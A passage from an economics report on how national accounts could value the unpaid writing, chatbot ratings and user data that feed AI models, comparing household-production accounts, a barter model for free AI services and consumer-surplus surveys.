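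Finding the people to pay would also be difficult. Kandpal and Raffel note that most web pages have no machine-readable record of their author, and a name would not be enough to send someone money. Paying by the word could also fill the web with machine-written text, since a chatbot produces words far more cheaply than a person.

Kandpal and Raffel also consider whether developers owe writers anything. They imagine a software engineer who reads a blog post about the programming language Rust, uses it to make her company's products faster and wins a promotion. Few people would say that she owes the blogger part of her raise. On this view, a language model also learns from public writing and turns it into something new. But even if the engineer owes the blogger nothing, the post was productive, because she could not have done the work as quickly without it.

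Compulsory payment might also protect the largest companies from competition, since a small developer could not afford a $21 billion bill. Kandpal and Raffel suggest royalties, which would give writers a percentage of a model's revenue and avoid the upfront cost. Royalties would also give statisticians a real payment to record. Dividing the money among writers would still require a choice between Shapley values and simpler rules such as payment by the word.

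### Which price could national accounts use?

National accounts value goods and services at the prices people pay, so statisticians can use licence fees directly for the text that developers license. Applying those fees to unpaid text is much harder. Statisticians can estimate a homeowner's rent because many similar houses have tenants. The closest equivalent for an unpaid forum answer is Reddit's bulk licences, because they cover billions of ordinary posts. At that rate, ten trillion words would cost about $4 billion, compared with Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of $250 billion for American "AI GDP" in 2025. But that rate comes from one seller and would change with a new court ruling, so it is too weak a basis for an entry in official GDP.

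Marginal contributions and Shapley values start from the value of the finished model and divide it among the sources of text. If customers pay for the model, their payments are already in GDP, so a Shapley calculation could at most show how much of the developer's income to attribute to writers. Adding the writers' shares to GDP would count the same income twice. A calculation that includes only text also credits writers with what chips and engineers contributed.

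Replacement cost is the most usable of the three for unpaid text, but only in an extended account. Statisticians already use wages to value unpaid housework in such accounts. To apply the same method to writing, they would count the hours people actually spent, value those hours at the wage for similar work and record the result once, in the year the people wrote. Kandpal and Raffel's calculation starts from the number of words in each model's training text, so it can't be used to count those hours.

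## Can household production accounts value online writing and feedback?

Statisticians have valued cooking, cleaning, childcare and other unpaid work by time for decades, in extended accounts called household production accounts.

### Hours, wages and household equipment

The American household production account starts with time diaries, which the Census Bureau collects each year by asking about 9,000 people how they spent a particular day. Bridgman, Craig and Kanal (2022) use these diaries in *Accounting for Household Production in the National Accounts* to estimate that Americans did 308 billion hours of household work in 2020.

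Statisticians use the third-person test, which the economist Margaret Reid proposed in 1934, to decide which hours are work. An activity is production if the household could pay someone else to do it and get the same benefit. Driving to the supermarket passes, but driving to the beach for pleasure doesn't, because nobody else can enjoy the beach for you. Enjoying the work doesn't disqualify it, so an hour of weeding counts even if the gardener loves it.

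The rest of the calculation is short:

value added = hours × wage + services of household equipment

Suppose someone spends an hour cooking a meal. A cook's time costs $15 an hour, and an hour's use of the stove and pans is worth $1, so the value added is $16. Adding $8 for ingredients brings the meal's value to $24, which is the figure to compare with the price of a restaurant meal.

BEA includes only equipment that it can link to household work. *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics* (Bridgman, 2026) splits appliance services between cooking and housework and counts half of car use. It leaves out personal computers because people also use them for leisure. Leaving them out has little effect on an account of cooking and cleaning, but would omit the main tool from an account of online writing.

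### Three ways to price an hour

Suppose a lawyer who earns $80 an hour spends three hours painting her living room. A general housekeeper would cost $15 an hour and a professional painter $30. Her work is worth $45 at the housekeeper's wage, $90 at the painter's wage and $240 at what she could have earned in those hours.

Applying a specialist's hourly wage to a householder's hours can overstate the value of the work, because a professional might finish the room in two hours and charge $60. Statisticians can correct for this by lowering the wage. Landefeld, Fraumeni and Vojtech (2009), in *Accounting for Household Production*, use 75 percent of the specialist's wage for cooking, cleaning, gardening and odd jobs, and the full wage for childcare, shopping and travel. They admit that 75 percent is arbitrary. United Nations guidance also recommends specialists' wages, chosen with some judgement.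 An apprentice's pay, for example, may suit home repairs better than the average tradesman's.

The argument for using the forgone wage is that the lawyer gave up $240 to paint the room, so the painting must have been worth at least that much to her. This assumes she could have found three more hours of paid work and wasn't painting for fun. Landefeld and colleagues mention highly paid doctors who garden or cook for their guests, but a doctor's high wage doesn't make the vegetables she grows more valuable.

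The table shows what American household work was worth in 2004 at different wages. The hours are the same in every row. For the forgone wage, Landefeld and colleagues use the average pay of all workers.

| Wage | Value of household work | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Federal minimum wage | $1.4 trillion | 12% |
| Housekeeper | $2.2 trillion | 19% |
| Specialist, adjusted for skill | $2.4 trillion | 21% |
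| Specialist | $2.9 trillion | 24% |
| Forgone wage | $7.3 trillion | 62% |

The choice of wage has much less effect on long-run growth. Before adjusting for prices, GDP grew by 5.5 percent a year between 1985 and 2004. Adding household work lowers this to 5.2 or 5.3 percent, whichever wage is used. But over a single year, a change in the wage can affect the value of household work more than a change in hours does. BEA uses the housekeeper's wage, which rose from $10.93 to $12.71 between 2019 and 2020. Hours of household work rose by less than 3 percent that year, but their value rose by 19 percent.

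### American and British totals

Bridgman's figures for 2024 add up to about $5.6 trillion of value added by household production, or 16 percent of an extended GDP that includes it. Including the ingredients, fuel and other materials households use, the total is $7.5 trillion. Because households produce these services only for consumption, the services make up a larger share of extended consumer spending, 30 percent.

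Britain's Office for National Statistics valued unpaid household services at £1.7 trillion in 2023, or 61 percent of GDP. The comparable American share is about 19 percent.

Much of the threefold gap between British and American estimates of household production must come from how statisticians value housework, since British families probably don't do three times as much of it. For many services, the ONS multiplies what households produce by a market price and then subtracts the cost of materials. It uses taxi prices for miles travelled and a price per load for laundry. It infers hours of unpaid childcare from the time children spend outside schools, nurseries and other formal care, and values them at childminders' rates. The BEA counts only the time when childcare is a parent's main activity, and values it at a housekeeper's wage.

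The British approach is an output method, and the American approach is an input method. The difference matters for online feedback because a click that takes a few seconds may replace several minutes of paid work.

### Where volunteers fit

Much online writing benefits strangers, so volunteer work may be a closer comparison than cooking for one's family. The 2008 SNA raised the question of how to value volunteers' work but, as the United Nations notes, offered no preferred method. Newer guidance, which Zwijnenburg and Payne (2024) summarise, separates organisation-based volunteering from direct volunteering, in which people help others without an organisation.

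Landefeld and colleagues exclude volunteering from their American account, but the ONS includes volunteering through organisations such as charities. It takes the hours from a survey of people who volunteer often and applies different wages to different kinds of work. By this measure, volunteering hours in Britain fell by more than 40 percent between 2014 and 2023.

Editing Wikipedia seems to fit the British category, since a nonprofit runs the site. Answering a stranger's question on a forum is more like direct volunteering, although it takes place on a company's website. A survey could easily miss this forum work, because someone who spends twenty minutes a night explaining how to fix boilers may not think of it as volunteering.

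### What 76 billion hours online are worth

Nakamura and colleagues treat all amateur online content as volunteer work and value it by the time people spend on it. They treat the free services that websites provide to users as barter and value them separately.

The data on hours come from the Technology User Profile, a survey in which American adults who own connected devices report how long they use each device and what they do on it. The share of people online who created content rose from 28 percent in 2006 to about 80 percent in 2016. In 2016, 166 million people spent 76 billion hours creating content, up from 13 billion in 2006.

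That is about an hour and a quarter a day for each creator, which seems high. The definition of content is broad enough to include pressing "like" on someone else's post. The survey also doesn't measure how long people spend on each activity, so Nakamura and colleagues divide people's time online according to the share of their activities that create content. If someone spends 20 hours a week online and reports ten activities, two of which are liking posts and sharing photos, this approach would assign four hours to creating content, even though the liking and sharing may have taken ten minutes.

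The table shows the value of the 76 billion hours at different rates. The housekeeper's row uses BEA's 2019 wage for comparison, and the Facebook row uses a 2014 rate.

| Basis for the rate | Rate per hour | Value of 76 billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' pay | About $33 | $2.5 trillion |
| Average wage | About $20 | $1.5 trillion |
| Housekeeper's wage | $10.93 | $830 billion |
| Study of Facebook and earnings | $2.10 | $160 billion |
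| Television advertising | $1.48 | $113 billion |

Valuing the hours people spent making amateur content at programmers' pay would have added about $200 billion a year to output growth between 2006 and 2016. Nakamura and colleagues point out that this would completely offset the stagnation of GDP. Valuing the same hours at the television rate would have added only about $9 billion a year.

The television rate is the value of the content viewers receive in exchange for each hour of commercials they watch, which was about $1.48 in 2016. Nakamura and colleagues reason that writing Facebook comments and watching commercials are both mainly leisure, with some useful output as a by-product.

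Household accounts do not assign a lower wage to people who enjoy the work. A gardener who loves gardening is assigned the same hourly wage as one who finds it boring, if they produce the same result. A better reason for a low rate is that an average hour of posting and liking produces little that anyone would pay for. That may well be true, but the price of television advertising is weak evidence for it. A single rate also values an hour of liking photos the same as an hour of writing an encyclopedia article.

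### How a study of Facebook leads to $407 billion

Nakamura and colleagues prefer a rate based on the economist Luis Armona's study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges. Students who had access to the site in 2004 earned about 1 percent more a decade later. Their wages were 0.6 percent higher, and they were slightly more likely to have a job.

Applying that 1 percent to the country's total wages and profits gives a gain of $137 billion in 2014. Dividing that gain by the about 65 billion hours people spent creating content that year gives $2.10 an hour.

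The calculation extrapolates a long way, from students at particular colleges to everyone with a phone. Some of the students may also have got jobs that would otherwise have gone to other people, in which case the country gained less than the students did. The calculation also assigns the whole gain to time spent creating content, although the students benefited from access to the network, which includes reading other people's posts as well as writing their own.

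The biggest problem with using the rate to value AI inputs is that it measures how social media affected its users' own earnings. Those earnings are already in GDP, and they tell us little about what a post is worth to a reader or an AI developer. Announcing a new qualification to 500 acquaintances might help someone's career without improving a language model trained on the post. A clear explanation of how to repair a pump could be useful to readers and developers even if it earns its author nothing.

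Nakamura and colleagues value user-generated content at $407 billion for 2025. They found no precise figures for hours spent creating content after 2016, although other sources suggest that time on social media stopped growing in 2017. If people still spent about 76 billion hours creating content in 2025, the estimate implies about $5.40 an hour, more than two and a half times the rate for 2014.

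The rate for years other than 2014 is adjusted in line with the hourly "earnings" of television viewers, which have risen because spending on programmes has grown much faster than viewing time. Much of the increase in the estimated value of online content since 2016 may therefore come from television budgets rather than from what people posted.

### Could someone else be paid to post or rate?

The third-person test would exclude part of this total. A wiki could pay a freelance writer for an article, and a software company could pay a programmer to answer customers' questions, so both activities pass. A grandmother's comment on a photo of her grandchild fails because the family would not want the same words from a hired stranger. A "like" generally fails for the same reason. Companies sell fake likes, but buyers want them only because other people will mistake them for real ones.

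These examples stretch the test a little, because it usually concerns benefits to members of a household. Most of the benefit of an encyclopedia article goes to readers the author will never meet, so it makes more sense to ask whether those readers, or the site, could have hired someone else to write it.

Chatbot ratings are harder to classify. Developers already pay annotators for similar work. If a user reports that code crashes, an annotator could have run it and found the same fault. But only the user knows whether a suggested birthday message sounded like something she would write to her brother. A hired substitute could guess, but the developer would get different and probably worse information. Feedback about personal taste could therefore fail the test because the user is the best person to give it.

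Failing the third-person test is a strange reason to exclude something from a measure of AI's inputs, because the test separates work from leisure and personal care and was not meant to identify valuable information.

### Work done during leisure

Another difficulty is that people often rate and post while doing something else. Statisticians have the same problem with secondary childcare, such as watching a child while cooking. American parents of children under 13 did about five hours of it a day in 2019. BEA leaves it out, partly because the surveys have not recorded it consistently and partly because nobody knows what wage to assign it. Being on call usually earns less than doing the work, but it is unclear how much less.

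According to Zwijnenburg and Payne, international guidance recommends counting a secondary activity only when someone would normally have to buy a separate service to replace it. Under this rule, a detailed correction to a chatbot's answer could count, since developers buy corrections from annotators. Rephrasing a question would not, because no developer would hire someone to do it for the user. The guidance leaves the effects of digitalisation for further work.

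Some feedback comes from observed behaviour, such as abandoning a chat, which takes no time beyond the chat itself. An account based on hours has to value that feedback at zero, even if a developer can learn from a million abandoned chats exactly where the model goes wrong.

### How much of this content trains AI?

Nobody has measured how much of the $407 billion represents content that developers use for training. The share could be small, judging by Reddit's archive. If each of the roughly 17 billion posts and comments it held at the end of 2023 took one minute to write, users spent about 280 million hours writing them. That is less than half a percent of the 76 billion hours that Americans supposedly spent creating content in 2016 alone. At five minutes each, it would still be less than 2 percent.

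Reddit is only one website, and developers also train on photos, videos and long articles. A social network may be able to train its own models on posts that other developers cannot access. Still, a large part of those 76 billion hours must have gone into likes, short comments and other activity that produces little text. If a tenth of the 2025 total went into training data, that portion would be worth about $41 billion. One percent would be worth about $4 billion.

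Neither figure would estimate what writers contributed to AI in 2025, because models trained that year also learned from much older text, and most posts also had human readers.

### A rough value for chatbot ratings

Unpaid ratings are a better test of the method because their main economic use is to improve the product. Consider a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million users who each have about ten conversations a week, or roughly 50 billion a year. This example assumes that users rate 1 percent of the conversations, that a click takes six seconds, and that one rating in ten comes with a written explanation that takes another minute. The table values the users' time at Nakamura and colleagues' rate for 2014, at roughly the average wage in 2016, and at the top rate for annotators that Kandpal and Raffel cite.

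| Activity | Number per year | Hours | At $2.10 | At $20 | At $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 500 million | 830,000 | $1.75 million | $17 million | $42 million |
| Explanations | 50 million | 830,000 | $1.75 million | $17 million | $42 million |
| Total | 550 million | 1.7 million | $3.5 million | $33 million | $83 million |

These amounts are small for a company with 100 million users, and every assumption behind them is invented. If users rated 5 percent of conversations, the totals would be five times as large.

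Valuing clicks by the time users spend on them also lowers the figures. The user had already read the chatbot's answer for her own purposes, so her click took only six seconds. An annotator would have to read the question and answer first. If that took three minutes at $20 an hour, each rating would cost $1, and replacing all 500 million clicks would cost $500 million, which is 30 times the value of the users' time at the same wage. An American-style input method would give the lower figure, while a British-style output method would give the higher one.

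But no developer would buy 500 million ratings at a dollar each. Ratings repeat one another, and a developer could probably learn most of what it needs from a much smaller sample. If five million were enough, the replacement cost would be $5 million, less than the value of the users' time at $20 an hour. Housework rarely has this problem. A family that hires a cook needs about as many dinners as before, so the price of one dinner times the number of dinners is a fair guide to what it would spend.

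The $17 million value for clicks is a reasonable measure of people's effort at an average wage, but not of the developer's gain, which depends on how much the ratings improve the model. The quality of ratings may also differ: users may press the thumbs-down button because they dislike a correct answer, while an annotator may have instructions to check the facts. Statisticians could lower the wage for users' ratings, as Landefeld and colleagues do for home cooking, but they have no better basis for choosing the discount.

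### When AI does the household's work

Household accounts mostly value labour, on the assumption that people's effort produces most of the output. Coyle and Poquiz point out that this will become a bigger problem as AI improves, because if machines take over the work, valuing people's hours at a wage will no longer capture what the household produces.

Suppose a family spends ten hours a week cleaning, which is worth $150 at $15 an hour. It then buys robots that take over eight of those hours, and their services cost $10 a week. The account now shows $30 of labour and $10 of equipment, so recorded output falls from $150 to $40, although the house is just as clean. Coyle and Poquiz therefore call for separate measures of household capital and productivity.

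The same thing can happen to online writing. If a volunteer needs five hours to write an encyclopedia article, her work is valued at $100 at $20 an hour. If a chatbot writes the first draft, she might finish in one hour, and the value would fall to $20. If the chatbot is free, there is no spending on it to offset the drop, and BEA's account doesn't include her computer either. Nakamura and colleagues find that the quantity of content people make with AI has grown very quickly since 2020. Yet if the time people spend on social media has levelled off, a count of hours would show almost none of this growth.

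Statisticians could avoid part of the problem by counting articles and answers and pricing each one, much as the ONS prices a load of laundry. But AI would change the price too. If a chatbot can write a passable article for ten cents, a wiki that lost its volunteers would not pay someone $100 to write one. It might still pay someone to visit the town in the article and check whether the museum is open, or to repair a pump and report whether the instructions worked. A useful account of volunteers' writing would then have to value the information they add to the chatbot's draft, rather than the time they spend typing.

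## Should free AI services be counted as payment for users' data?

Household accounts value what people give online by the time they spend. Another approach is to value it by what they get in return. Someone who uses a chatbot for free receives a service that costs money to run, while the developer gets her attention, her questions and perhaps her corrections. If this is barter, the cost of the service could serve as a price for what she gave.

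### How free services already enter GDP

Under the standard rules, nothing needs to be added to GDP for free AI services. The United Nations draft says a commercial firm's free products are already in GDP, as part of the price of whatever they help to sell. A social network charges advertisers enough to cover the cost of attracting an audience, and the advertisers recover that money through the price of the soap or shoes they sell. Other firms give away a basic version of a product to attract buyers for a better one, whose price covers the cost of both.

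Most ChatGPT users are on the free version, according to Fortune (2025), while its developer, OpenAI, promotes paid ones. TechRadar's *ChatGPT may be free to use* reports that OpenAI has since begun showing advertisements to free users and to customers on its $8-a-month plan.

The standard argument assumes that a firm's sales at least cover its operating costs. OpenAI had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot, but spent $34 billion, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. This gap weakens the argument less than its size suggests, because at least $10.6 billion of the spending went on research and development, which statisticians count as investment. Revenue also exceeded the $7.5 billion that OpenAI recorded as its cost of revenue, which probably includes much of the cost of running its models.

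GDP can omit a free service that investors are paying for. Suppose a developer rents $20 of computing to serve free users and earns nothing from them that year. The cloud company's value added rises by $20 and the developer's falls by $20, so GDP stays the same even though people used the service. If some of those users buy subscriptions three years later, GDP will include that revenue then.

Even when sales cover the costs, household consumption doesn't include the free service. According to the United Nations draft, the standard accounts in effect treat the platform as the user of its own free services, and any benefit to households as a side effect of producing advertising and data.

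### The barter model

Economists have debated since the 1950s whether to count free radio and television as household consumption. Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik apply the same idea to AI. In their model, a manufacturer sells soap, and an information firm runs an AI service and sells advertising space to the manufacturer. The official accounts contain these identities, in which labour and capital costs include profit:

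advertising sales = information firm's labour and capital costs

soap sales = manufacturer's labour and capital costs + advertising

GDP = soap sales

The AI service does not appear in any of them. Nakamura and colleagues add a trade in which households pay for the service with their attention and personal data, which the model calls user services:

AI service to households = user services from households

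advertising sales + AI service = information firm's labour and capital costs + user services

GDP = soap sales + AI service to households

Nakamura and colleagues' model values both sides of the trade at the cost of providing the service. For a service that carries advertising, they infer that cost from advertising revenue. They treat the free version of a paid AI product as marketing for the paid version, and estimate its cost from what firms spend on marketing.

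Counting free AI services as payment for users' data adds only the part of a service that users don't pay for. If a customer pays $8 a month for a chatbot and advertisers pay another $2 to reach her, the $8 is already in household consumption. Treating the exchange of services for data as barter adds the $2, less the cost of selling the advertisements.

### A free service that costs $20

Suppose the information firm spends $20 on its AI service and sells $20 of advertising. The soap maker adds $80 of its own labour and capital and sells its soap to households for $100. For simplicity, households receive all income and spend all of it.

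| | Official accounts | Barter, households use the service | Barter, the soap maker uses the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information firm's output | $20 | $40 | $40 |
| Information firm's value added | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Soap maker's value added | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| Households' value added | $0 | $20 | $0 |
| **GDP** | **$100** | **$120** | **$100** |
| Household consumption | $100 | $120 | $100 |
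| Household income | $100 | $120 | $100 |
| Household saving | $0 | $0 | $0 |

When households use the service, the information firm's output rises by $20, but it also uses a new $20 input, the user services, so its value added doesn't change. The extra $20 of GDP belongs to the households, which the model treats as small businesses selling their attention and data. Their income and consumption both rise by $20, so their saving doesn't change.

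When the soap maker's sales staff use the same chatbot to translate customers' questions, the service counts as a $20 input to making soap. The attention and data the staff supply in return count as $20 of extra output for the soap maker. Neither firm's value added changes, so GDP stays at $100.

The effect on GDP therefore depends on how much people use free AI at home and how much at work, which nobody has measured well. Nakamura and colleagues divide digital media between personal and work use based on surveys of internet time that ended in 2016, then extend the series using data from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and their own judgement. They divide AI the same way. They caution that the size of the result is very sensitive to these assumptions.

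### Does barter count the same $20 twice?

In the example, households paid for the AI service when they bought the soap, because the soap's price included the advertising. Adding another $20 of consumption seems to count that payment twice. According to the United Nations draft, recording the service as consumed by both the household and the platform would be double counting in GDP, but useful in an extended account.

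Statisticians could avoid the problem by splitting the price of an advertised product, such as soap, between the product and the free service. The United Nations' *Guidance Note on Recording and Valuing "Free" Digital Products* (2022), written while statisticians were preparing the new standard, gives an example in which a household pays $300 for an advertised product and the accounts record a $280 product and a $20 free service. The service now appears in the accounts, and GDP in the note's imaginary economy stays at $510.

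The argument for adding the $20 is that households supply the audience the information firm needs to sell advertising. Nakamura and colleagues compare this addition with existing imputations, including the one for bank accounts. But statisticians can look up an interest rate for a bank deposit, and they have no similar figure for a chatbot user's attention.

Experts also disagree about which free services involve a trade. The guidance note leaves out broadcast television because viewers only wait through the advertisements, whereas Nakamura and colleagues count it. The note was prepared by experts who had not agreed to recognise attention as a service that households produce.

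The double-counting objection is much weaker for a free chatbot that runs at a loss. If investors cover its cost, households have not already paid for it through the prices of advertised goods or subscriptions. Treating the exchange of data for the chatbot as barter would then add a service that official GDP omits.

### The optional account in the 2025 rules

The 2025 System of National Accounts keeps free services out of the standard accounts but encourages countries to show them in an extended account. The United Nations draft describes a trade much like the one in the barter model, and it also values both sides at what the service costs. However, the platform's imputed payment to the household is rent under the rule that consent to data collection is not production. Total GDP in the extended account still rises by $20, but the account attributes that production to the platform.

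In a variant of this account, the household exchanges unpaid posts, rather than data, for the free service. It uses $20 of the service to produce $20 of posts, which the platform uses to build a data asset. Household consumption doesn't change, but the platform's investment in data rises by $20.

The table compares the methods for a free service that costs $20 and that households use.

| Change from the official accounts | Splitting the price | Barter model | Extended account, data | Extended account, posts |
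|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | $0 | +$20 | +$20 | +$20 |
| Household consumption | $0 | +$20 | +$20 | $0 |
| Investment in data | $0 | $0 | $0 | +$20 |
| Household income | $0 | +$20 | +$20 | $0 |
| Household saving | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Producer of the extra GDP | None | Households | Platform | Platform |

In the variant for posts, the people who write them are counted as adding no value. The accounts set the value of the posts equal to the value of the free service, then subtract the service as an input, which leaves zero. Someone who spends five hours writing a repair guide is counted the same as someone who posts one word. The guidance note mentions in a footnote that households could instead have some value added, but doesn't say how to estimate it.

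When users live abroad, whether payment for their data counts as rent or as the purchase of a service also determines which country's GDP includes the extra $20, just as it does for cash payments.

### Why the cost of the service is a poor price for data

The United Nations draft lists four ways statisticians could value the trade: the platform's cost of providing the service, the value of the service to the household, the value the household places on the privacy it gives up, and the benefit the platform gets from attention and data. It recommends using the platform's cost, which is the easiest to estimate and matches how statisticians value other data.

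The guidance note argues that the platform's cost should equal its benefit, because a rational platform will keep spending on free services until it is no longer worthwhile. This reasoning applies only to the last dollar it spends. A developer may learn far more from its first million conversations than from its hundredth million, so a total of $20 of service could bring in data worth $200.

The cost of providing the service can also change for reasons unrelated to the data. If better chips cut the cost of a year's free service from $20 to $5, users' conversations could stay the same, but their value in the accounts would fall to a quarter of what it was, and users would appear to contribute less.

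The barter method also values identical data differently depending on whether the person who supplies it pays for the service. If a subscriber lets a developer train on her chats, the method adds nothing for her data because she already pays. In the model of Nakamura and colleagues, a free user who opts out of training gets the same imputed payment as one who doesn't, but the guidance note would exclude users who opt out of data collection.

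### What barter adds to American growth

Nakamura and colleagues value all the free content that American businesses produced in 2025 at $1,489 billion. Advertising supported $538 billion of this, and the other $951 billion was marketing, such as company websites and free versions of AI tools. They then remove costs that don't produce content, such as the pay of advertising sales staff, which they put at about a quarter of digital revenue. Only the part that households use adds to GDP.

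The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Estimating the Impact of “Free” AI Services on Growth and Productivity* summarises the effect on average annual growth, in percentage points. The productivity figures cover only private business.

| Period | Added to GDP growth | Added to total factor productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1995 | 0.04 (from 1929) | 0.01 (from 1948) |
| 1995–2022 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
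| 2022–2025 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

Adding 0.22 percentage points to annual growth for three years makes the economy about 0.7 percent larger by 2025. This figure includes newspapers, television, search engines and games, so it isn't an estimate of what free chatbots contributed. Even the AI category includes marketing material that companies made with AI. Nakamura and colleagues think AI is the likely reason the annual effect on GDP growth rose by 0.13 points after 2022.

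These effects are modest because free digital content makes up only about 3 percent of the economy. Nakamura and colleagues weight products by their share of output, as productivity statistics do. Weighting the content by time instead would raise measured productivity growth dramatically, because Americans spend nearly a third of their time online.

Most of the added growth comes from falling prices rather than more spending. Between 2015 and 2025, free content added 0.03 percentage points a year to GDP growth before adjusting for prices and 0.15 points after adjusting for them.

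Falling prices also raise productivity. Suppose a developer's spending on free AI doubles from $20 million to $40 million while the number of users rises by 60 percent. If the price of AI content falls by 41 percent, the quantity of content rises to about 3.4 times its earlier level. The firm's new output has grown much faster than the user services it received in exchange, and the difference counts as productivity growth.

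### A price index made from training data

The 41 percent is the average annual fall between 2022 and 2025 in an index for AI content that Nakamura and colleagues had to build themselves. Half of the index is the price of cloud computing, which has been roughly stable since 2016. The other half is an index for AI software, based on industry research showing that the datasets used to train AI double in size every eight months.

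Training data that doubles every eight months grows 2.8-fold in a year. If software trained on 2.8 times as much data counts as 2.8 times as much software for the same money, its price falls by about 65 percent. The geometric mean of this price and a stable cloud price falls by about 41 percent, which matches the reported figure.

The table shows what the same calculation would give if datasets grew more slowly. In each case the developer spends $20 million on free AI content in both years, and cloud prices don't change.

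| Growth of training datasets over the year | AI software price | AI content price | Second-year content at first-year prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0% | 0% | $20 million |
| Twice as large | −50% | −29% | $28 million |
| 2.8 times as large | −65% | −41% | $34 million |

Developers can enlarge a dataset cheaply by downloading more of the web. The index counts the extra text as a lower price for AI, which raises measured output. The writers' work therefore affects these adjusted growth figures, even though the accounts don't record it as an input. Some of the 0.18 points of extra productivity growth may come from text whose writers were not paid.

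Dataset size is also a rough guide to a chatbot's quality. Doubling the text makes a model better but not twice as good, but an index of dataset size also misses improvements from better training methods and human feedback. In Korinek and McKelvey's index, which uses test scores, the cost of an AI answer falls by about 94 percent a year. With that index, free AI would add much more to growth. The 0.22 points could therefore be too high or too low, and Nakamura and colleagues call their estimates preliminary. They expect AI prices to stabilise soon.

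They also argue that the price declines matter even to people who reject treating the exchange as barter. If free AI is part of a bundle that households pay for when they buy soap, they are getting more for their money. The United Nations draft accepts this when a free product, such as a translation tool, directly replaces one that people used to buy. Where nothing similar was on sale before, it leaves the effect out of the standard accounts, because estimating it would take assumptions that other statisticians could not easily defend or reproduce.

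### What people would accept to give up AI

Some economists prefer to value free services by their worth to users. They measure consumer surplus, the most a user would pay for something minus what she does pay. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure of growth that includes this surplus (the B stands for benefits).

Researchers can ask people how much money they would accept to give up a service they already have. In an experiment on Facebook, participants chose between keeping their access and leaving the site for a month for a payment of between $1 and $1,000. According to Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025), the researchers made these choices matter by carrying out the decisions of one in every 200 participants and checking that those who took the money stayed off the site. From the results, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate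 that Facebook added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to the growth of welfare in the United States between 2004 and 2017.

Collis and Brynjolfsson later applied the approach to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. They estimated that Americans gained about $97 billion from it in 2024. They multiplied 82 million users by $98 a month, the average amount users would want to be paid to give up all such tools. American revenue from these tools was only about $7 billion, according to their Wall Street Journal article, which Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes.

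Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, give newer estimates and more detail. They offered each respondent one amount, chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500, to give up all AI tools for a month. They then fitted a curve to the answers:

share accepting an offer of p dollars = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b ln p))

Here a and b are the numbers that best fit the curve to the answers. The median valuation is the offer that half of users would accept. The mean is the area under the curve for the share who refuse, from $0 to $500. In March 2026 the mean was $124.50, and multiplying it by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the figure for July 2026 at $183 billion. The average valuation fell slightly after March, so the increase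 since then came from new users.

### How much weight the surplus estimates can bear

The median valuation in March 2026 was $11.48, less than a tenth of the mean. If every user had the median valuation, the total would be about $16 billion. The mean is much higher because 12 percent of respondents refused even $500. The calculation treats each of them as valuing AI at $500 a month, so they account for roughly $60 of the $124.50 mean. Some of them may value it at far more, in which case the total based on the mean is too low.

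But unlike the Facebook participants, people in the AI surveys did not have to give anything up, and those who refused $500 did not forgo real money. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that hypothetical answers may be biased. They argue that any bias is probably similar in each survey, so the change over time is more informative than the level.

Almost half of the respondents use AI for work. A freelance translator might refuse $500 to give up her chatbot because she would lose more than that in earnings without it. Those earnings are already in GDP, so adding the full value she places on the chatbot would count some of that income twice.

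The survey question also covers all AI tools together. Someone who would want $100 to give up all chatbots might give up one of them for a dollar and switch to a competitor. The survey results therefore can't show how much users gain from any particular developer.

### Why surplus measures welfare, not production

GDP-B's creators agree that official GDP measures production, but they want a different measure because GDP can fall when people replace something they bought with something free, even if they are better off. For example, when WhatsApp replaces paid text messages, GDP records the loss of telephone revenue but not the benefit of free messages.

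They also point out that advertising revenue is a poor guide to what a service is worth. Advertisers pay for the number of people who see an advertisement and have little reason to care how much each person enjoys the content beside it, and some services, such as Wikipedia, have no advertising.

Consumer surplus and production cost can change independently. Suppose a free service costs $20 to run and its users would want $200 to give it up. If the developer halves its costs, the service's value under the barter model falls to $10, but users would still want $200 to give it up. If users grow tired of the service, the surplus may fall to $50 while the developer's costs stay the same.

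Almost everything people buy also creates some surplus. A household that pays $40 a month for tap water might demand thousands of dollars to give it up, but GDP includes only the $40. An account that added the surplus from chatbots but not from water would make chatbots look far more important than they are. *Sex, Drugs and Economics* makes a similar objection to GDP-B, arguing that growth figures that include the benefits of a few selected goods are doubtful because people may be getting less benefit from others.

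GDP-B also can't supply a price for users' data. Its creators answer the barter argument by saying that their surveys measure what users gain after allowing for the time and data they give up. If a woman values a chatbot at $30 a month but would want $10 to make up for sharing her conversations, she should accept $20 to stop using it. That $20 is her net gain, and it doesn't show what her data was worth to the developer.

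### People outside the exchange

Barter describes some unpaid inputs reasonably well. A user of a free AI service gives her prompts and corrections to the company that provides it, and she agrees to its terms before she starts. Someone who posts photos on a social network that trains its own AI models is in a similar position, since she gets free hosting in return.

Treating free AI services as payment for data doesn't fit the case of a gardening blogger whose site a developer copied. In national accounts, a transaction between two parties normally requires mutual agreement, which a United Nations guidance note interprets as prior knowledge and consent. Ticking a box to accept a platform's terms may be enough, but the blogger accepted no such terms and may not know that the developer has her writing.

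The blogger can use the chatbot like anyone else, but she would have the same access if she had never written a word. If she does use it, the barter model counts the service as payment for her attention and data as a user, which leaves nothing as payment for the blog.

Counting free services as payment for data only partly covers a forum user whose answers Reddit licenses to an AI developer. The user gave Reddit the posts in exchange for a place to publish them, and the developer then paid Reddit. A developer that copied the same answers without a licence would have given nothing to the user or to Reddit.

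Statisticians could still record the blogger's text as a gift to the developer. The guidance note already has an entry of this kind, an imputed transfer from households to the platform for access to their data. But the value of that transfer is based on the cost of the platform's free services. The blogger received no service in return, so statisticians would need another way to value the gift.

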